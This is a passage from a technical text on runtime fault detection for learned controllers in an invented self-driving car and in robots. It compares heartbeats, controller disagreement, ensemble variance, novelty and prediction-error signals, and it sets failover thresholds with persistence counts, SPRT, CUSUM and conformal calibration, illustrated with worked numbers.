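The baseline can keep the machine safe only if failover happens while the state is still recoverable, so a monitor must detect faults quickly as well as reliably. Suppose the invented car is driving straight along the lane centre when the steering command becomes wrong and stays wrong. A 1-degree error takes the car out of the recoverable set after 2.3 s, a 3.8-degree error after 1.1 s, and a 10-degree error after 0.55 s. Detecting the fault, confirming it and switching must all fit into that time.

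### Late, missing and impossible commands

The simplest signals to monitor require no information about the road. A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. The monitor restarts a timer at each heartbeat and raises an alarm if the timer runs out. The car's controllers send a command every 50 ms, so a 60 ms timer detects a crashed controller before the car has travelled 1.3 m.

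A heartbeat sent by a separate part of the program can continue after the controller has stopped computing steering commands. The loop that computes the commands should therefore send the heartbeat itself, and include the number and time of the camera image it used. The monitor can then also detect a controller that keeps computing new commands from an old image. However, a heartbeat doesn't show whether the commands are correct.

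Limits on the command catch some wrong values before they reach the actuator. The baseline's 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration corresponds to 10 degrees at the steering wheel, but a 10-degree limit would block a 12-degree swerve around an obstacle. A 15-degree limit would allow the swerve, but it would also allow a faulty 14-degree command on a straight road.

A limit on the rate of change helps detect sudden faults. If the command may change by at most 2 degrees per control period, a jump from 2.4 to 14 degrees triggers an alarm immediately. But a faulty command that climbs by 1 degree per period never triggers the alarm, even though it is 10 degrees off after half a second.

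### Disagreement between controllers

The monitor can measure how far each controller's command is from the median of the three. This takes almost no computing time, and it catches a wrong command that passes every limit, as long as the other two controllers are right. The table shows what happens when the other two are not both right, in cases where the correct command is 2.2 degrees.

| Controllers with the fault | Commands (degrees) | Median | Largest distance from the median | Controller that looks faulty |
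|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0, 2.4, 6.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 | the faulty one |
| Two | 2.2, 6.0, 6.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | the healthy one |
| Three | 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 | none |

When two of the three controllers share a fault, the median is wrong and the healthy controller looks like the outlier, so dropping the outlier would remove the only healthy controller. The largest distance is 3.8 degrees whether one controller is faulty or two, so the monitor can't distinguish these cases. If a shared fault is plausible, lasting disagreement should therefore trigger a failover. When all three share the fault, only ordinary noise separates their outputs, and disagreement can fall to zero.

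In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested whether disagreement between two controllers could predict the 6,500 occasions on which Tesla's first-generation Autopilot disengaged or the driver took over. They compared Autopilot's steering with that of a separate neural network, using 420 hours of real driving by 16 cars. They raised an alarm when the difference averaged more than about 3.3 degrees over one second.

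Fridman and colleagues' method classified 90.4 percent of one-second windows correctly. Their abstract presents this figure as the share of difficult disengagements predicted, which is a different measure. Half the windows came from ordinary driving and half from the periods around a disengagement (5 s before to 1 s after), but these periods make up less than 3 percent of the full recordings. If the method was wrong in 9.6 percent of windows of each type, about four out of five alarms in the full recordings would be false. In the car, a one-second window would also take up nearly all the time available for an error of 3.8 degrees.

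In the same work, two image classifiers disagreed on 23 percent of 50,000 photographs. They disagreed on 57.6 percent of the photographs that the main classifier got wrong. On the other 42.4 percent, both gave the same wrong answer, so comparing them gave no warning.

A monitor that relies on disagreement among learned controllers can miss most failures. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot. A monitor based on disagreement among three learned controllers caught 32.2 percent of the failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5 percent of the successful runs. It caught 19 of 20 dropped needles, but none of the 20 slipping needles or 10 frozen cameras. It probably missed the frozen cameras because all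 three controllers received the same images.

### Variance within an ensemble

A single controller can also contain an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same job from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to differ more elsewhere, so the monitor uses the spread of their outputs as its score.

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) used ten networks to drive a simulated truck on a one-way motorway. Each network estimated the future reward for every available action by adding the outputs of a trainable part and a fixed random part. During training, the trainable part learned to compensate for the random part in familiar situations. In unfamiliar situations, the random parts still differed, so the networks' estimates spread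 out.

The score was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. It settled at about 0.01 in ordinary traffic, and Hoel and colleagues set the limit at 0.02. Among the actions with scores below the limit, the truck took the one with the highest mean estimate. If no action qualified, it stayed in its lane and braked at 4 m/s².

In one test, the truck approached a stopped vehicle at 25 m/s, with slower traffic blocking the next lane. Training had included no stationary vehicles. Maintaining speed, the ensemble's preferred action, would have caused a collision. But the score passed the limit as soon as the vehicle came within the 200 m sensor range, and the truck braked in time. A single network trained for comparison braked too late.

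In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane. The score was above 0.025 for changing lanes but about 0.015 for gentle braking, so the truck stayed in its lane until the car had passed. Scoring each action separately let the learned controller keep driving, whereas a single score for the whole situation might have triggered a failover.

These are a few chosen scenarios, and Hoel and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the fallback. The stopped vehicle was also an easy test of timing, because the truck needed only 78 m of the 200 m to stop. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), found that the score also rises for rare events within the range of the training data. An ensemble can still miss an error that all its members learned from the same data.

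The coefficient of variation suits reward estimates better than steering commands. On a straight road, three healthy commands might be 0.10, −0.10 and 0.06 degrees. Their standard deviation is less than 0.1 degrees but more than four times their mean, so the coefficient would suggest a serious fault. The standard deviation alone is a better measure for steering commands.

The standard deviation of a controller's sampled commands is a misleading sign of unreliability when there are two good options. Suppose a monitor draws sixteen different steering commands from a controller for the same image, and half pass an obstacle on the left at −12 degrees and half on the right at 12. The standard deviation is 12 degrees, although every command is good. If an unreliable controller instead spreads its commands evenly between −4 and 4 degrees, the standard deviation is only about 2.3 degrees.

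Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, avoid this problem by using entropy, which measures how widely the commands are scattered over a set of bins. With bins 1 degree wide, the two swerves fill two bins and have an entropy of 1 bit, while the confused commands fill eight and have an entropy of 3 bits. However, when Huang and colleagues adapted the measure to their surgical tasks, it caught only 29.4 percent of the failures, though it raised no false alarms.

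### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also check whether the input is unfamiliar. It usually compares features, the numbers that a network computes from an image, because raw pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar two images are. One method stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the nearest stored ones.

Römer and colleagues use random network distillation, which avoids storing the data. They take a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its output on inputs from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ on unfamiliar inputs, and the size of the difference is the score.

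This signal can come before any other because it doesn't depend on a bad command. If the roadworks become visible 60 m ahead of the invented car, the monitor has 3 s before the car reaches them. But it misses faults that leave the input looking normal, such as a reversed steering command or a camera stuck on an ordinary image. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a learned measure of unfamiliarity applied to the robot's wrist camera caught all 40 runs with simulated blood on the lens but only 1 of 10 camera freezes.

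An unfamiliar input also does not always lead to a bad command. A lorry in an unusual colour may look unlike anything in the training data, but it does not change where the lane is. Suppose 50 of the car's next 1,000 journeys include an unfamiliar scene, and the controllers fail in 5 of those. A monitor that recognised unfamiliar scenes perfectly and triggered a failover each time would cause 45 false failovers. *SAFE* (2025) points out that the problem is worse for robots meant to take on new tasks, because they are expected to handle unfamiliar input.

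To separate harmless novelty from failure, Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if recent inputs are unfamiliar and the commands are also uncertain. They tested this on three simulated and two real tasks, changing the shapes, sizes or starting positions of objects. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Condition for an alarm | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm, as a share of the run |
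|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal high | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both signals helps, but the monitor still raises a false alarm in 35 percent of successful runs, which would be far too often for a car. The monitor that accepts either signal raises alarms very early mainly because it flags nearly every run.

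### Predicted and observed motion

A model of the machine uses the current state and the command to predict where the machine should be a moment later. The monitor compares this prediction with the measured motion. Suppose a car's steering jams straight ahead as it enters a bend with a radius of 400 m. After 0.45 s, the car is 10 cm from its predicted position. A gyroscope reveals the fault sooner because it measures no rotation when the car should be turning at 2.9 degrees per second.

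A jammed actuator, a burst tyre or ice creates a gap between a vehicle's predicted and actual motion, but different faults can produce similar gaps. In *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots*, Peddi and Bezzo (2023) trained a decision tree to identify the fault in a ground robot from errors in its predicted position and heading. If the result is close to the boundary between two faults, their system looks for a corrective controller that would be safe under both. A car that always hands over to the same baseline controller doesn't need to identify the fault, unless the fault also weakens the baseline.

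This signal misses a bad command that the machine carries out correctly. If all three controllers wrongly command 6 degrees, the car turns exactly as the model predicts for 6 degrees, so the gap is zero.

Faults can also occur in hardware downstream of the command. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency airworthiness directive in November 2025 after an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command. The autopilot stayed engaged, and the aircraft briefly lost some altitude. According to the directive, Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in an elevator and aileron computer as a possible contributing factor. EASA warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, exceed the aircraft's structural limits, and it required operators to replace or modify the affected computers. A computer with corrupted data may still send outputs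 on time and within limits, so a heartbeat and a range check could miss the fault. Comparing the commanded pitch with the measured pitch could reveal it, but only after the aircraft had started to pitch.

Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to images. Their model learns from successful runs how the view should change after a given series of commands, and the monitor scores how poorly the actual view fits. With the camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6 percent of the 320 failures and raised 2 false alarms in 80 successful runs. With so few successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 percent.

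The full monitor caught 9 of 10 frozen cameras, but a version that ignored the commands caught only 2. An unchanging picture can be normal for a stationary robot, but not for one that has just received a command to move. But the full monitor took 1.7 s on average to detect a frozen camera, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for such a simple fault. In the car, this check could compare consecutive images and look for the usual sensor noise.

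The monitor caught failures an average of 0.98 s after they began. The delay ranged from 0.07 s for blood on the lens to 3.4 s for an unfamiliar starting position. If the car's monitor were equally slow, a 0.98 s delay would be just short enough for a steering error of 3.8 degrees but too long for one of 10 degrees. Performance also depended heavily on the camera view. With a fixed camera showing the whole workspace, the monitor caught only 46.2 percent of the failures.

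### Predicted exit from the recoverable set

The remaining signal is a prediction that the next command would take the machine out of the recoverable set, the states from which the baseline can still recover. It detects faults whatever their cause, but only those that move the machine towards danger. The alarm comes late by design, just before the baseline would lose its ability to recover.

The prediction depends on an accurate state estimate and an accurate model of the plant. When a loose camera mount makes the example car's lane estimate drift by 5 cm per second, a monitor that takes the car's position from the same camera doesn't detect the drift. If the monitor uses the baseline's separate sensor, it detects the drift, but the prediction triggers a failover only when the car has almost no margin left. An alarm set to trigger when the two lane estimates differ by 0.2 m goes off after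 4 s, with 0.4 m to spare.

A predicted system failure is a signal about the whole system, while unfamiliar input and disagreement are signs of trouble in its components. Chakraborty and colleagues argue for monitoring the whole system because many perception errors never cause it to fail. A vision error may do no harm to a stationary robot but could be catastrophic for a fast drone. They report that their TaxiNet failure detector, which learned from images that lead the aircraft off the runway, did better than detectors based on prediction error or uncertainty.

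An error's duration matters as well as its size. A steering error of 1 degree that lasts 0.1 s moves the car about 1 mm off its path, and the following commands correct it. A component monitor would count this as an error, while a system monitor would correctly ignore it. But component signals can come earlier and help to locate the fault. They are also the only warning when a hidden fault has disabled the baseline while the learned controllers are still driving well.

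A reasonable design therefore uses component signals for mild responses, such as slowing down when the road looks unfamiliar, and fails over immediately only for a predicted exit or a clear hardware fault. Lasting disagreement between controllers also justifies immediate failover, because there may be too little time left to respond once the car's motion shows which one is right.

### Detectors for general-purpose robots

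Much of the work since 2025 concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model can attempt many tasks, so training a separate failure detector for each task is impractical. *SAFE* trains one small network to detect failures from the model's internal features, using successful and failed runs of several tasks. The network adds less than 1 ms to each decision.

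The usual measure for these detectors is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Chance is 50 percent. *SAFE* reports the following average AUCs on simulated tasks not seen in training.

| Signal | AUC on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities for its outputs | 54–62% |
| Variance among ten sampled actions | 71% |
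| Distance between features, best version | 74% |
| Small network trained on features | 78% |

The model's confidence in its own output was therefore a poor sign of success. Sampling ten actions worked better, but it slowed the two models timed in the experiment by factors of 1.5 and 2.2. If one of the car's controllers normally took 40 ms, the same slowdown would increase its time to between 61 and 88 ms, past its 50 ms deadline.

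An AUC for whole runs doesn't show whether an alarm came at the right moment. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) therefore watched 500 simulated runs of each of three models and marked when the robot first went wrong. *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal part at the start, and its alarm came too early or too late in the examples Ma and colleagues show. Their own detector learns first from irregularities in the robot's actions and then from a small number of runs with the start of failure marked.

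The best version of Ma and colleagues' detector reached an AUC of 90.5 percent for one model and 85.8 percent for another when measured moment by moment on unseen tasks. For OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time, the AUC was only 66.5 percent. They suggest that the detector has less information in this case because OpenVLA makes no overlapping plans to compare. On whole runs, the detectors from *SAFE* scored between 55 and 73 percent in Ma and colleagues' tests, compared with 71 to 84 percent for the same three models in the original experiments. Fewer training tasks probably explain part of the difference, since Ma and colleagues trained on three tasks and tested on seven, while *SAFE* did the reverse.

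A controller can also fail while its actions remain steady. When Ma and colleagues trained a detector only on irregular actions, its AUC for one model was 31 percent, well below chance. That model often failed by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which probably looked more regular than normal work. *ActProbe* (2026), which also relies on the robot's actions, reports alarms before a failure becomes visible and a 9 percent lead in early-detection AUC on unseen tasks. But in Ma and colleagues' moment-by-moment tests, it scored only 55 and 65 percent on the two models.

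A robot can also move consistently without making progress on its task. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore combines a check on whether successive plans agree with a vision-language model that checks video for lack of progress. Huang and colleagues tested a monitor inspired by the video check, which caught about a fifth of the failures and raised false alarms in 12 to 16 percent of successful runs. It processed only one image per second, during which the hypothetical car travels 20 m.

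Reported alarm times also need careful interpretation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can achieve a low average detection time by flagging every run immediately, or by flagging very few. Ma and colleagues report that at their detector's most accurate setting, its average alarm came before the average start of failure. This is encouraging, but an average can combine alarms that came far too early with others that came too late. All these experiments used robots that handle objects, so their alarm times don't apply directly to a car.

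### Which signal finds each failure soonest

The table applies these signals to the invented car. The matches are a judgement based on the calculations and experiments above, because no experiment has compared all the signals on one vehicle.

| Failure | Signal that finds it soonest | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| A controller stops or runs late | heartbeat timer and time stamp | about 60 ms after the last command |
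| A command jumps or leaves its range | rate and range limits | in the same control period |
| The camera image freezes | comparison of consecutive images | within a few control periods |
| One controller gives a plausible wrong command | distance from the median | in the same control period for a large error, later for slow drift |
| Two controllers share a fault | disagreement, with failover instead of removing the outlier | as soon as their commands clearly differ from the healthy one |
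| All three controllers drift together | comparison with the baseline's separate sensor | after 4 s for a drift of 5 cm per second and a limit of 0.2 m |
| The road is unlike the training data | distance of the input from the training data | possibly before the car reaches the difficult stretch, but with many false alarms |
| The steering jams or a tyre bursts | gap between predicted and measured turning | soon after the car's response changes |
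| A cause that nobody foresaw moves the car towards danger | predicted exit from the recoverable set | just before the baseline loses its ability to recover |

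## Setting the failover threshold

The monitor has about 0.55 s to trigger a failover after a 10-degree steering error. Suppose all three controllers share this error, which accelerates the car sideways at 2 m/s². After t seconds, the car has moved t² metres and is drifting at 2t metres per second. The baseline, correcting at the same 2 m/s², needs another t² metres to stop the drift. The total of 2t² reaches the 0.6 m margin when t is about 0.55 s, or ten full control periods.

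Detection can't use all ten control periods, because switching controllers and moving the steering also take time. Suppose the switch takes one control period (0.05 s) and the steering motor needs another 0.1 s to respond. If the fault begins just after a sample, a persistence count of n (the number of consecutive samples that must exceed the threshold) takes 0.05n s to complete. The total delay is then 0.05n + 0.15 s, so n can be at most seven if the total is to stay within 0.5 s.

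An alarm that counts as prompt in a robot study can be too late for the baseline. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines failure time as the moment when a robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone has to intervene. The car's 0.55 s run out before it reaches such a point, when it is only 0.3 m from the lane centre.

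### Counting false failovers

At 20 Hz, the monitor takes 72,000 samples an hour. If a healthy system's score exceeds the threshold in 0.1 percent of samples, that makes 72 exceedances an hour. A persistence count of three requires three exceedances in a row. If exceedances were independent, this would happen about once in 14,000 hours.

But consecutive samples are rarely independent. Low sun that degrades one camera image is still there 50 ms later. If each exceedance has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next sample, the average run is two samples long, so the 72 exceedances an hour form 36 runs. A quarter of these runs, nine an hour, reach three samples.

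| Persistence count | Delay before the baseline steers | Total drift | False failovers if samples are independent | False failovers if exceedances come in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 s | 0.08 m | 72 an hour | 36 an hour |
| 3 | 0.30 s | 0.18 m | one in 14,000 hours | 9 an hour |
| 7 | 0.50 s | 0.50 m | practically none | one in 1.8 hours |
| 10 | 0.65 s | 0.85 m | practically none | one in 14 hours |

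With correlated noise, even a count of ten gives a false failover every 14 hours, and when a real fault occurs, the failover comes too late to keep the car in its lane. Waiting longer does little to filter out noise that lasts as long as the wait. The designer could instead raise the threshold, but to get one false failover in 1,000 hours with a count of seven, only one sample in about 560,000 could exceed it, assuming that runs stay as long as before. The designer can also address the cause of the runs, for example by shading the camera.

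In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) object to false-alarm rates like the 0.1 percent figure because they depend on how many decisions the detector makes, which the designer can choose. They recommend stating the expected time between false alarms instead. The designer can measure this by running the complete rule, including the persistence count, on recordings of healthy driving and dividing the hours recorded by the number of failovers. Multiplying the per-sample rate by itself to account for the persistence count is correct only if the samples are independent.

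### Weighing the two errors

Let p be the probability that a fault is present, C_false the cost of a false failover and C_miss the cost of a missed one. Failing over has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Failing over is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Missing a fault and falling back unnecessarily can both cause harm. A car that brakes for no reason on a fast road may be hit from behind, and a fallback can do harm in other ways, as the Cruise collision showed. Peddi and Bezzo give another example, in which a robot applies the correction for the wrong fault and drives into an obstacle.

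Suppose that one in 10,000 needless failovers leads to a crash, that one in ten missed faults does, and that the crashes are equally bad. The expected harm from a missed fault is then 1,000 times that from a needless failover, so the car should fail over when p, the probability of a fault, exceeds about 0.1 percent.

To find p, the designer also needs to know how common real faults are. Suppose a real fault begins every 1,000 hours and then keeps the score above the threshold. In that time there are 36,000 false runs, so a single exceedance is very weak evidence of a fault. Each further exceedance halves the number of false runs that remain. After six samples there are 1,125 false runs for every real fault, and after seven there are 563, which brings p above 0.1 percent. The cost rule therefore gives a count of seven, which is also the highest count the time budget allows.

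Without any failover, the car would have 0.0001 crashes an hour from this fault. With a count of seven, needless failovers alone cause about 0.00006 crashes an hour, so failover removes less than half of the risk. With a count of three, they would cause 0.0009, nine times the risk of having no failover. No choice of count can make up for the monitor's shortcomings here.

These figures assume that a timely failover always works. If the baseline prevented only half of the crashes, C_miss in the rule would halve and the limit on p would double to 0.2 percent. The score would then have to stay high for eight samples, one more than the budget allows, so the car would be safer without this failover.

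Weak fallbacks occur in practice. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* analyses 30 failures that remained after its monitor and fallback were in place. These were failures to complete a mission, not necessarily crashes. The paper classes all 30 as cases where the fallback activated but was insufficient, and 9 also as cases of late or missing detection. Lowering the threshold alone would have left many of these failures unsolved.

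### The sequential probability ratio test

A persistence count treats a score just above the threshold like one far above it. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, uses the size of each score. It needs two probability models, f₀ for the scores of a healthy system and f₁ for those of a faulty one. After each score x, the program adds

log(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

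to a running sum. The term is positive if the score is more likely under a fault and negative if it is more likely without one. The program stops and decides that there is a fault when the sum reaches log A, and that there is none when it falls to log B. Otherwise it takes another sample. For a false-alarm probability α and a miss probability β, Wald's approximate limits are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

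If the samples are independent and the two models are right, no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer samples on average.

Suppose the car's monitor compares the voted steering command with one computed from the baseline's separate sensor. In a healthy car, the difference is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the designer wants to detect a steady error of 1 degree. Each difference x then adds x − 0.5 to the sum. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the limits are 6.9 and −4.6. In a faulty car, the sum grows by 0.5 per sample on average, so the test takes about 14 samples, or 0.7 s, which is well within the 2.3 s before a 1-degree error takes the car out of the recoverable set.

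The false-alarm probability of 0.001 applies to each test, and the monitor has to start a new test whenever the last one finds no fault. A test takes about nine samples when there is no fault, so the monitor runs about 7,800 tests and raises about eight false alarms an hour. Restarting also delays detection when a fault begins after the sum has nearly reached −4.6, because the sum has to climb all the way back before it can reach the upper limit.

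Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a sequential test that doesn't need f₀ and f₁. They monitor systems in which both the controller and its barrier certificate come from training, so the certificate may be wrong. Their barrier function is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and under a valid certificate it doesn't rise on average while the system runs. The monitor starts with evidence M = 1 and after every step multiplies it by

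1 + λ × (change in the barrier function).

The program chooses λ before it sees the change. If the barrier rose over the last few steps, the program chooses a larger λ so that M grows quickly if the rise continues. If the certificate is valid, M doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5 percent, the alarm limit is 20. The bound covers runs of any length and doesn't require independent steps, which is an advantage over the persistence count.

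In a simulation with a valid certificate, Cao and colleagues ran the system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. Even from the worst starting state, only 0.9 percent of runs raised an alarm within 400 steps, below the permitted 5 percent.

They also tried limits that change during a run. Starting high and falling towards 1/α avoids early false alarms and keeps the guarantee, while starting low gives earlier warnings but weakens the guarantee. Cao and colleagues prove that if a schedule of limits fixed in advance drops below 1/α at any step, some process that satisfies the certificate will exceed the permitted false-alarm probability.

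The early limit did best in a simulated fault test of a robot arm driven by a learned controller. Cao and colleagues rotated the arm's commands, removed small movements or pushed the hand, and locked the brakes when the alarm went off. The results below show how often the arm left its permitted workspace in 180 faulty runs.

| Alarm limit | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|
| No alarm and no stop | 83 (46%) |
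| Higher at the start | 65 (36%) |
| Constant | 40 (22%) |
| Lower at the start | 19 (11%) |

The early limit raises the guaranteed bound on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent per run, though Cao and colleagues report no alarms in fault-free runs. The stop also reduced the number of tasks the arm completed from 12 to 10. Many of the remaining exits came within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. A method that accumulates evidence can't handle the fastest faults, so it also needs a direct limit on large errors.

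### CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, removes the delay caused by a sum that has gone far below zero. In the form that Urbina and colleagues use, the monitor starts with S = 0 and updates it at every sample by

S ← max(0, S + |r| − δ),

where r is the difference between predicted and measured behaviour. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit τ, then resets S to zero. The designer chooses δ so that |r| − δ is negative on average in a healthy system.

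Suppose δ is 1.5 degrees and τ is 9 degrees in the invented car. Ignoring noise, a 10-degree error adds 8.5 to S per sample and raises an alarm at the second sample. An error of 3.8 degrees adds 2.3 per sample and raises an alarm at the fourth. The rule therefore responds faster to more dangerous faults. It can also still raise an alarm when a low reading interrupts a fault. If the differences are 4, 4, 1, 4 and 4 degrees, S takes the values 2.5, 5, 4.5, 7 and 9.5, and the alarm comes at the fifth sample. With a threshold of 3 degrees and a persistence count of three, the single low reading would restart the count, and none of the five samples would raise an alarm.

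The test misses small steady errors. If the steering is always 1 degree off, |r| stays below 1.5 on average and S keeps returning to zero, even though the car leaves the recoverable set after 2.3 s. A smaller δ would catch this error but also let more noise accumulate. Correlated noise alone can drive up S, as it can the persistence count, so the designer has to set τ by running the rule on long recordings.

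Urbina and colleagues compared CUSUM with a single-sample test in a room-sized water treatment plant, setting each to a false-alarm probability of 0.01. They made a pH sensor report false values, which both tests detected, and made an acid pump keep running while it reported that it was off, which only CUSUM detected.

Recent work on robots applies the method to learned controllers. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score how uncertain a controller is as it generates each movement, with no extra computation. Their detector accumulates the score with CUSUM, and its limit is set from successful runs, according to Cao and colleagues. Rao and colleagues report that the detector identifies failing runs well before they end.

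### Conformal thresholds

Setting a limit from successful runs raises the question of how many runs are enough. Conformal prediction gives an exact answer without a model of the scores. The designer collects n scores from healthy operation, sorts them, and uses the kth smallest as the threshold, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The next healthy score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α if it is exchangeable with the other n scores, meaning that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and at most a fraction α of those ranks lie above the threshold.

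For a rate of 0.1 percent, n must be at least 999. With 999 scores, k is 999, so the threshold is the largest score in the collection. With 998 scores, k rounds up from 998.001 to 999, but there is no 999th score, so the method gives no finite threshold.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few scores. With 50 scores and a target of 10 percent, the rule selects the 46th score, and a new score exceeds it with probability 5/51, or 9.8 percent. The ordinary 90th percentile is the 45th score, which a new score exceeds with probability 6/51, or 11.8 percent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected percentile and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

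Even with the correction, the guarantee is an average over the collections the designer might have gathered. The largest of the 999 scores in any one collection may happen to be low, so there is about a 5 percent chance that the true exceedance rate is above 0.3 percent, three times the target.

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy with driving data. A 50 s drive provides 1,000 samples, but they all come from one road in one kind of weather, and neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so they can't stand in for 1,000 separate observations. Summer recordings don't represent winter roads. Retraining a controller changes its scores, so the designer then has to collect new ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty for robots that attempt new tasks. The guarantee needs calibration runs like the test runs, but there are no runs of a task the robot hasn't yet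 attempted.

For TaxiNet, Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated their detector on images that lead to failure instead of healthy ones, so that the guarantee would cover misses. To meet their target of flagging 99.5 percent of these images, the detector had to raise an alarm whenever it gave a failure probability of at least 1.9 percent, instead of the usual 50 percent. If those probabilities were accurate, this threshold would minimize expected harm when a miss is about 50 times as harmful as a false failover.

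They tested it on five runways in the evening, a time of day missing from the training and calibration data. Two of the runways were also new.

| Threshold | Failure images flagged | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Calibrated in advance | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test | 99.5% | 87.3% |

On average, the detector fell only slightly short of its target, but on one new runway in clear weather it flagged 98.1 percent of failure images, missing almost four times as many as intended. On the other new runway, it missed few failures but raised many false alarms, and overall accuracy fell from about 83 to 71 percent.

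A detector can flag a much larger share of failures than it helps prevent. Chakraborty and colleagues connected a detector that flags 99 percent of failure images to a fallback that slows the aircraft. The share of starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway fell from 25.75 to 14.83 percent. In some of the remaining states, the aircraft may already have been too close to the edge to recover.

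### Guarantees per sample and per trip

A guarantee of 0.1 percent per sample would allow 72 exceedances in a one-hour trip. A passenger cares about the chance of at least one false failover during the trip, and to limit that chance the designer needs one score per trip. Römer and colleagues use the largest score in each calibration run. If α is 0.1 percent and the threshold is set from the largest score in each of 999 healthy trips, on average at most one new trip in 1,000 has a false failover.

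The same method works with a persistence count. At every moment of a trip, the designer takes the smallest of the last seven scores, then keeps the largest of these over the whole trip. The system would fail over on that trip exactly when this number exceeds the threshold. Since each trip produces a single number, correlation between samples within a trip no longer matters, though correlation between trips still does, for example if all 999 took place in the same week.

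Robot studies usually accept much higher false-alarm rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of the largest scores, so about one successful run in ten raises a false alarm. This may be acceptable when an alarm makes the robot abandon its task or a person take over, as in *SAFE*. In a car that makes four trips a day, it would cause a false failover every two or three days. The measured rate can also be higher than intended, as it was for Römer and colleagues' monitor, probably because altered objects made their test runs unlike the calibration runs.

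Even with a limit on the chance of a false alarm per trip, the chance of at least one also grows with the number of trips a fleet makes. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error among the trips. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 trips below 5 percent, each trip is allowed only a 0.005 percent chance. Their evidence limit then rises from 20 to 20,000, which slows detection, and a conformal threshold would need 19,999 calibration trips.

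Several designs let the threshold vary during the run. *Foresight* (2026) uses

threshold at time t = μ(t) + q × σ(t),

where μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at that time and σ(t) describes how much they vary. For each calibration run, the program finds the largest distance above the average, measured in units of σ(t). It then takes q as the 1 − α quantile of these distances. The threshold is therefore higher during parts of the task in which healthy scores are normally high, such as the moment when a gripper touches an object. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold of this kind to control how many successful runs its detector flags.

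*VLA-FAIL* (2026) rejects basing the threshold on elapsed time because its tasks vary greatly in length, so a given time doesn't correspond to the same stage in every run. The objection applies even more to cars, because ten minutes into a trip one car may be on a motorway and another in a car park. The threshold should therefore depend on the car's situation.

### Thresholds that change with speed and position

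The monitor may wait longer when the car would take longer to leave the recoverable set. If that time is T seconds, the longest persistence count is (T − 0.15)/0.05, rounded down. The table applies this to a 10-degree steering fault, assuming that healthy exceedances come in the same runs as before. At 10 m/s, each degree of steering produces a quarter of the sideways acceleration it does at 20 m/s.

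| Situation when the fault begins | Time available | Longest count | False failovers per hour in that situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, lane centre, straight road | 0.55 s | 7 | 0.56 |
| 20 m/s, lane centre, 400 m bend, fault steers outwards | 0.45 s | 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 m/s, already 0.3 m towards the edge | 0.39 s | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 m/s, lane centre, straight road | 1.39 s | 24 | 0.000004 |

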